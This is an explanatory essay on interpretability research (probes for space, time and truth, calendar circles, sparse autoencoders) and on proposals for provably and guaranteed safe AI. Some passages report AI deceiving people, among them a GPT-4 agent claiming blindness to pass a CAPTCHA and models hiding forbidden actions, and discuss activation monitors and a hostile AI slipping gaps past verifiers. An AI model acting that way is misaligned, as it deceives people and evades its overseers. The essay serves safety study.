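The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights to keep the probe from memorizing its examples. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if it gives accurate predictions for names outside the training set, the information must already be in the activations in a simple form.

The table gives the results for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

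| Names | Number | Quantity predicted | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
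| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units, did hardly any better than the linear one, which suggests that the model represents space and time linearly. The fit improved through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Results were good except for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, because most of its bridges, schools and housing projects are obscure.

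A probe could predict locations well even if the model only represented which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its own training data and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probes many times, leaving out one country each time, and tested them on the missing country. For each town, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to the town's true location than the town's own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. This error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the town's country was left out of training. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents actual coordinates, since a model that only represented membership in regions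 larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

A model might also contain a map and never use it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. They gave the model a sentence stating that a famous work was written in "19", fixed this neuron at different values, and recorded the model's prediction for the next digit. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off a neuron linked to location, the model did worst at tasks like naming the continent after a passage about Mount Etna. These tests are stronger evidence than the probes because they show an effect on what the model writes, though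 they cover only a few neurons.

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view, held by critics of language models, that such systems learn a vast number of correlations but no coherent picture of the world behind the text. A list of coordinates falls well short of a full world model, which would let a system work out what happens when something in the world changes. Gurnee and Tegmark accepted this, writing that their representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". They considered coordinates a basic ingredient of one and conjectured that the language model combines them into something more complete, but did not claim to have shown this.

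The distinction between statistics and a world model is also less sharp than their abstract suggests. Linguists had already recovered rough positions for a few hundred well-known cities from how often their names occur together in text. The statistics of language therefore contain geographic information, and a network that compresses enough text might well reproduce it. The measurement has held up better than the interpretation, and interpretability researchers still cited it in 2026 as a standard example of geometry inside a language model.

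### A direction for truth

Language models sometimes produce statements that they represent as false. OpenAI described an agent built on GPT-4 that claimed to be visually impaired to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA. A probe that could read truth from a model's activations would help people catch such cases. Several groups had trained probes for this, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that one of them failed on statements containing "not", probably because it had learned something that usually goes along with truth.

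In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark built simpler datasets to find out what such probes detect. Each dataset used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or a claim that one number is larger than another. Some contained the same statements with "not" added, or two statements joined by "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on less tidy claims that others had collected.

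Marks and Tegmark were especially concerned that a probe might detect probability instead of truth. True sentences are often more likely than false ones. In the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. A probe that works on both kinds of statement must be detecting more than probability. As a further check, they trained probes on 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token.

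Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which activations affected the model's answer. They ran the model on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved all its activations. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto and copied in the saved activations, one token and one layer at a time, to see which ones moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of these activations were on the city's name, and some were at the point where the model gave its answer. Marks and Tegmark studied a third group, on the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model seemed to store a summary of the whole sentence.

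When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most, true and false statements formed separate groups. In the middle-sized model, true and false claims that one number was larger than another separated in the opposite direction to claims that one was smaller, but in the largest model both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that smaller models represent something cruder than truth, such as how closely "Beijing" is associated with "China". This association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so training a probe on both should cancel it out. Probes trained this way did transfer better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers judged whether Spanish translations were correct with over 95 percent accuracy.

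The usual way to train such a probe is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap. This helps with sorting statements but can lead away from the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which takes the difference between two averages:

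θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones.

To test the two methods, mass-mean and logistic regression, they added the direction each had found, θ, to the model's activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. A score of 0 meant no effect, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. They also did the reverse, subtracting θ from the activations for true statements. They trained the probes on statements about cities, with and without "not", and ran the test on statements about Spanish-to-English translations. In the middle-sized model, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, even though it sorted the statements about equally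 well. In the largest model, mass-mean scored higher on the first test, 0.81 to 0.61, but slightly lower on the second, 0.95 to 1.00.

One control result weakens this evidence. The mass-mean direction from the text with no factual claims still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the middle-sized model. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so pushing the model towards "likely" would also push it towards "true". Intervening on negated statements would have separated the two explanations better. The transfer results do not have this weakness, because probes trained on probability did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements tend to be false.

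Later work also found evidence of a truth signal, but a more complicated one. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that true and false statements separate along two directions, one that applies generally and one that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two, which would explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann saw. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed one way such a signal can arise by training a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next.

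A signal that a model learns because it helps predict text may not match the truth where most texts are wrong. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledged that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also said they were not studying deception. Their result still stands for clear factual statements, but it does not provide a way to detect lies.

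### Days of the week in a circle

Gurnee, Marks and Tegmark began with a property they wanted to find and trained a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has named in advance. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Training chooses two tables of weights, E and D, to minimize

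‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in ReLU(Ex)).

The table E turns x into a much longer list, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. D then rebuilds x from what remains. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few nonzero entries. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that a computer can optimize. They call each entry a latent. To interpret one, they read the passages that activate it most strongly and try to describe what those passages have in common, such as references to living rooms.

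By 2024 many researchers assumed that each feature was a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two dimensions. Any two directions make a plane, so they had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of simpler ones. They called a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or are never active together, like markers for different breeds of dog. Points spread around a circle do not split in either way. Their two coordinates are not independent under any rotation of the axes, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical ones.

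Joshua Engels and his coauthors grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose directions were similar, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle, although the autoencoder had not been trained to look for them. They also automatically scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups for how hard they were to reduce, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In Mistral 7B, a newer model, they found circles for the days and months.

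To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, or what month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both did little better than chance on the same kind of problem written as plain modular arithmetic with numbers. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

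To intervene, the researchers fitted a probe that mapped the activations for day α to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

They replaced the point on the circle for one day with the point for another and set the rest of that token's activations to their average over all the questions. If the circle mattered, the model should answer as if the question had named the other day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying all the activations from a question that named the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the angle largely determined the answer.

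A second test favoured the sparse autoencoder. Its plane, learned at layer 8 of Mistral, was slightly less effective there than a probe trained for the purpose. But when Engels and colleagues used both at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked well, while the probe had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the autoencoder had found something closer to the model's real feature. They hoped that finding such features would eventually help turn networks into programs that people can formally verify.

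Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Other researchers objected to the word "linear" because a circular feature lies in a plane, and a model can still add it to its other features. Anthropic researchers argued on their Transformer Circuits Thread that this kind of linearity matters much more than whether a feature has one dimension, and that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues agreed and changed the title. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models arrange numbers in a helix and use it for addition.

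Two results from 2026 limit what one can conclude from the circle. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that Llama can represent days and months in a circle and still answer questions about them by ordinary base-10 addition. This is compatible with the interventions if the circle records which day the question names and the model does the sum another way. But it contradicts the simplest reading, that the model adds by rotating around the circle, as the small networks in the grokking experiments do.

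Engels and colleagues had noticed that the activations for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and those for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and concluded that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations smoothly around the circle at layer 2 of a Llama model and measured the effect 26 layers later. Little changed near each weekday, and then the model switched quickly from one day to the next.

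They then checked whether the gaps between days represent times of day. Adding a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved them by a similar amount. When they pushed the activations halfway to the next day, the model's predicted train time changed by about a minute. An equally large push along a separate direction linked to time of day changed it by one to two hours. The seven days also each formed a distinct cluster in thousands of web excerpts, once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding text.

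So the circular arrangement has held up in newer models, but the continuous clock has not. Gupta and colleagues cautioned that this may not generalize, since there are only seven days of the week and a feature such as color might behave differently. They also noted that regularities in text can produce such circles. Engels and Eric Michaud, listed first and second on the 2024 paper, commented on a draft of the Gupta paper.

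### Whether sparse autoencoders are useful

Sparse autoencoders became one of the main tools in the field after 2023, but nobody had a list of the features a model really uses to check their output against. Researchers usually measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations, which does not show that its latents match the model's own concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tried to settle the question by testing whether the latents help people train better probes, as they should if they correspond to concepts.

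The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, such as identifying whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. To build a probe from a sparse autoencoder, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to only those latents. They trained the competing probes on the raw activations, using five standard methods that ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks. They scored each probe by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

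With plenty of clean data, any reasonable probe should do well, so Kantamneni and colleagues also created four conditions in which meaningful latents ought to help:

- *Few examples:* training sets of between 2 and 1,024.
- *Unbalanced classes:* one class making up as little as 5 percent of the data.
- *Wrong labels:* up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Changed inputs:* test examples that differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

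They also guarded against finding a winner by luck, which can happen when a researcher trains hundreds of probes and reports the best test score. In their "quiver of arrows" method, they chose the best probe for each task on separate validation data and only then looked at its test score. They did this with and without sparse autoencoder probes among the options, and the difference between the two scores is what a practitioner would gain from having sparse autoencoders. For tests with wrong labels or changed inputs, where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared single probes directly.

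Sparse autoencoders did not improve results overall. With clean and plentiful data, the selection procedure picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. They also failed to improve the average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the inputs changed, they often did worse than plain logistic regression. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it had responded to the English words rather than the idea.

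Several early successes disappeared when the researchers used stronger baselines. One latent marked sentences as ungrammatical that a well-known grammar dataset labeled as correct. Many of them were ungrammatical, but logistic regression on the raw activations found the same labeling errors. Another latent showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a pattern that logistic regression also detected.

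Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for sparse autoencoders on one dataset, using latents from every token in a passage rather than just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which sparse autoencoders won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the probes on raw activations could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement over time.

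They did not take this as a reason to abandon the method. Even a perfect list of a model's features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Probing also starts with a concept that someone can already label, whereas sparse autoencoders are appealing mainly because they can find things nobody was looking for, as they had with the calendar circles. The paper is therefore strong evidence about how well they help detect known concepts, but only weak evidence about their use in discovering new ones.

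Kantamneni and Engels, both at MIT, led the project through a training program for safety researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the main senior author, and Tegmark and Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised, so the result is only partly the work of Tegmark's group. Engels had relied on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and, to his credit, helped publish evidence against them less than a year later.

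### From full understanding to monitoring

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December Nanda, Engels, Lewis Smith and five colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and now chose specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda's talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations, much as Marks and Tegmark had done with truth, worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda, Engels and Rajamanoharan had also worked on the probing study, so the two sets of negative results are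 not fully independent.

Tegmark had entered interpretability research as an outsider, but by 2025 he was part of the field. He and Michaud co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

Some researchers responded to the trouble with sparse autoencoders by going back to neurons. The field had largely given up on neurons because many respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further that October. His essay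 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could study networks directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, supplied measurements from the same company.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published on 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap offered a reason why neurons had looked so confusing. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron respond, while Shone and Dunlap also looked at what it adds to the model's output. One Llama neuron responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled,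 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

Others doubted that this makes large models readable. Tigges and colleagues had found that one model's predictions barely changed if it kept only about 8 percent of certain neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons per token, which anyone following a computation from beginning to end has to deal with, still rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

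The return to neurons makes the MIT group's earlier finding of space and time neurons look less odd. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark thought that single neurons were generally the wrong thing to study, because of superposition, and treated the ones they found as a lower limit on what the model represents. The calendar circles finding would also stand if superposition turned out to be wrong, since Engels and colleagues found the circles with ordinary probes as well as with sparse autoencoders. The group's use of simple probes has held up best. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and the 2025 study had found much the same for sparse autoencoders.

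In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Yoshua Bengio was one of the survey's five senior advisers. Barez and colleagues cover the known faults of sparse autoencoders, including latents that never activate, duplicates, and sets of features that change with the random seed used in training. They discuss Kolmogorov–Arnold networks among the designs meant to be interpretable from the outset. They warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence in a system, and they treat interpretability as one safety method among several.

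On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularize sparse autoencoders, announced that it had also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models' written reasoning had become less informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason was that models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and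 investigators needed to know why.

Lindsey wants to meet this need partly with monitors that read a model's activations directly. Linear probes are the simplest such tool, so the methods in the MIT papers are more relevant to the companies' current work than they were in 2023. But a monitor only has to recognize a warning sign, while Tegmark's plan to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in a safer form requires the fuller understanding that Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat as their main goal.

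## The argument for provably safe AI, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, less than six months after the pause letter, Tegmark published his fullest plan for making advanced AI safe, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), with Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research in California. They argued that a powerful AI should be run only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys rules people have chosen. Omohundro had written about related ideas in 2013, and Tegmark had presented his own in a 2018 talk, "Intelligible Intelligence". The paper's subtitle calls the plan "the only path to controllable AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. They describe the paper as a manifesto and report no experiments.

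### How a weaker mind could control a stronger one

The argument starts from Tegmark's point that even a superintelligence cannot do the impossible, such as prove a false theorem. Laws and punishments only deter people, whereas nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, however much they want to. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that makes it just as impossible to run forbidden programs.

People also need to recognize a valid proof, including one they could never have found. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can be hopeless for a person. Checking a proof is much easier, because a computer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, has a checker only about 300 lines long, and its running time grows in proportion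 to the length of the proof. A programmer can understand the whole checker without understanding any of the proofs it accepts.

The AI that finds the proof therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. It can be a black box, or even hostile, because a faulty proof will fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker. If this works, people could get useful work out of a powerful AI before anyone has solved alignment.

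The reasoning is sound for statements inside a formal system. But people want to know whether a machine will hurt anyone, and somebody has to translate that question into a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro leave this job to humans, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Giving an untrusted AI that role is much riskier than letting it search for proofs, because a hostile AI could leave a gap that the human reviewers overlook, and a valid proof would then certify a dangerous program.

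### From a learned skill to proved code

The plan has five building blocks. (A GPU is the type of chip on which companies train and run AI.)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture that provably meets a formal specification | Any of the four below |
| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device that provably meets its specification | A GPU that refuses to run code without a proof |
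| Proof-carrying code | Software that produces, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification | A program that proves it never reads another program's memory |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks a specification before it allows an action | A drone that will not take off without a proof of safety |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create or change other contracts | Voting rules for updating a contract |

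The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. Its early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro thought machine learning could now find proofs of much more demanding properties.

Producing such code takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing a specification, writing a program that meets it, and proving that the program does. Machine learning already beats people at discovery in many areas. For example, nobody knows how to hand-code a translator or chatbot as good as the trained ones. People would write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard part was writing the program and proving that it met the specification. Experts had done both for seL4, a small operating system kernel, but only with enormous effort, so AI would have to do this work.

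They were hopeful because AI was quickly improving at mathematics. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in Metamath's library, and two years later a group at Meta reached 82.6 percent. They also expected language models to speed up the search by breaking a proof into parts, as a human programmer does when explaining why a long program works. If a proof of length 2n has 2²ⁿ candidates, finding two halves separately means searching only

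2ⁿ + 2ⁿ

candidates. For n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. The saving depends on guessing the right halfway point, which is where a language model's rough intuition might help.

The finished systems would mostly not be neural networks, a view that Tegmark and Omohundro call controversial. They argue that a network's strength is learning, because training can improve it gradually. Once training has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program could carry it out on the same chips. The network could write that program itself, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, but this might require an AI already as intelligent as a person, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the first one's weights and extract the algorithm, which Tegmark had hoped interpretability would make possible.

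Tegmark and Omohundro expected that converting a neural network into a program would not reduce performance. Their evidence was that ordinary methods do better than networks at some basic tasks, such as filling in missing values in a table of a few variables. Language models are a very different case, since nobody has extracted such a program from one. The more promising route was for language models to write new programs along with their proofs.

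The paper ends with thirteen challenge problems, which fall into five groups:

- *Proving programs correct:* automating formal verification, collecting many programs with specifications and proofs, and extending the methods to programs that reason about probabilities and to quantum computers.
- *Reading neural networks:* automating mechanistic interpretability, and building test sets of networks trained on known algorithms, such as a method for sorting.
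- *Securing hardware:* a general theory of provably compliant hardware, formal models of tampering, sensors with trustworthy readings, devices that inspectors can easily check, and networks that survive attacks.
- *Governing people:* laws and institutions that give companies and individuals provably good incentives.
- *Finding applications:* AI that expires on a set date, works only in permitted places, or needs a steady supply of digital tokens that a regulator could cut off.

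Some of these are ordinary research projects, but others are extremely ambitious, especially in hardware, where Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack.

### A DNA synthesizer that demands a proof

In one scenario from the Center for AI Safety, terrorists use AI to design a virus and pay a laboratory to make its DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want to stop them at every stage by requiring proofs. For example, a DNA synthesizer, which builds DNA molecules to order, would make nothing until it had checked a proof of safety. How hard this is depends on how the specification defines "safety".

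Suppose the designers have a list L of dangerous sequences and an exact measure of similarity. They could specify that, for every order s,

the machine makes s only if no part of s is similar to an entry in L.

This is a statement about strings of letters, which current methods are well suited to proving. One proof would show that the screening program handles every possible order correctly. Another would show that the control software lets no command reach the chemicals without passing the screen. A third, much harder, would have to show that nobody could get around the screen by opening the case or replacing a chip. None of these proofs needs a model of biology, because biologists supply that knowledge when they write the list. But if they leave out a pathogen, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

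Tegmark and Omohundro also want something broader. They write that biochemical design software should refuse any design that is not provably safe for humans. Let M be a mathematical model of biology and ε the largest risk that society accepts. The rule becomes:

make s only if there is a proof that P(harm | s, M) ≤ ε.

M must now model everything a sequence might do to a person. Andrew Dickson (2024) pointed out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that a sequence might be dangerous as the genome of a virus, or only if someone inserts it into a human cell. He argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which Dickson took to be about the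 limit of the technology. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic was even blunter in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compared the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A model does not have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. M could treat every sequence as dangerous unless biologists have studied it and found it harmless. The proof would then be easy again, but the machine would reject nearly everything new, including material for new vaccines. A later version of the example, from a 2024 paper that Tegmark and Omohundro helped write, also requires the system to accept sequences that could improve human health, so one that rejects everything would fail. To meet both requirements, a machine has to use the biology to tell whether a new sequence is harmful.

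### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the idea of provably safe AI a more careful form, setting out a family of approaches. Its 17 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the writing, and Tegmark was one of six other core authors. Tegmark, Bengio, Russell and Dalrymple had discovered at the Bletchley Park summit how similar their plans were. The paper names seven earlier proposals as central examples of these approaches, including Tegmark and Omohundro's.

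A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then shows to what extent the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. This may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

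| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
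| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a tester knows how much of the system's possible behavior is still unexamined after a given amount of work. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, and that limit may be zero relative to the model. Engineers can mix levels, for example by modeling a car's sensors rigorously and other drivers more loosely.

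People are the hardest part of the world to model, and an accurate model of human behavior would be a kind of AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever one occurs. For example, a self-driving car must avoid a collision whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. This approach is easy to understand but can make a system very cautious, because it must prepare for unlikely behavior as carefully as for likely behavior.

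The world model can also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, and the AI is provably safe for n steps within the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 37 percent over 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 99 percent would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula also assumes that errors do not depend on the AI's choices. A capable AI searching for a plan that passes the verifier may find exactly the plans for which the model is wrong, so its designers would need a limit on the error that holds whatever the AI does.

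The 2024 plan depends less on interpretability than the 2023 one did. The AI can remain an unreadable neural network as long as its outputs pass the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention extracting a readable program from the network as a possible alternative, but suspect it may be harder. It may be easier to describe an AI's surroundings than its reasoning, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays it well. They also want a monitor that detects when events contradict the world model and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't just be switched off.

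To find the proofs, they would train an AI only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a proof checker. It would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to influence it, which makes the search for proofs safer. But because it knows so little, it could do little to help write the world model or the specification.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has a formal definition of harm, and a proof does not protect against a loophole in the rules, as Tegmark and his coauthors had acknowledged in 2015. Dickson used the example of misinformation to show how hard it would be to close the loopholes. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and a chatbot's designer cannot know where an answer will end up or whom it might influence. A measurable substitute for harm would leave gaps that a powerful AI could exploit, as Dalrymple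 and colleagues accept.

Tegmark and Omohundro replied that many valuable rules are much easier to state, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They noted that the code to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. These points are a good reason to start on formal verification now, but they don't show that the method will ever cover the harder rules.

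Dalrymple and colleagues added that most approaches to AI safety need some formal target, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is true, but a mistake in the target matters more if people rely on a proof and stop monitoring the system, because they may discover the mistake only after it has caused damage. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings can watch how people use it and correct the scoring.

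Dickson's main objection was that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the world. The software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was formally verified, so engineers could guarantee that certain bugs would not make it fail, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for only about 20 percent of the risk. Driverless cars also use formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Applying even a perfect theory of biology to a particular body would require detailed measurements of that body. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

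Dalrymple and colleagues answered that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so that others can challenge them. This is an advantage, particularly for regulators. They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must operate in a world that is predictable enough to model. This second argument is less convincing, because a verifier has to account for every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can choose one that doesn't depend on details it cannot predict.

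Omohundro replied online that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific criticisms but drew different conclusions from them. He accepted that engineers' limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious obstacles, but argued that over the next decade people would face much more powerful adversaries and have AI that was much better at mathematics. This answers the objection that proofs take too much work to find, but does little to address the difficulty of measuring a human body.

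Another reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* complained that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention synthesizers that cannot make *certain* pathogens, which would not require simulating a body. But they also propose a general limit on the risk from any sequence, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted designs that are provably safe for humans, so Dickson was criticizing real proposals. He was less fair in suggesting that supporters mostly expect failure rates of zero, since the 2024 definition explicitly allows for small, known probabilities.

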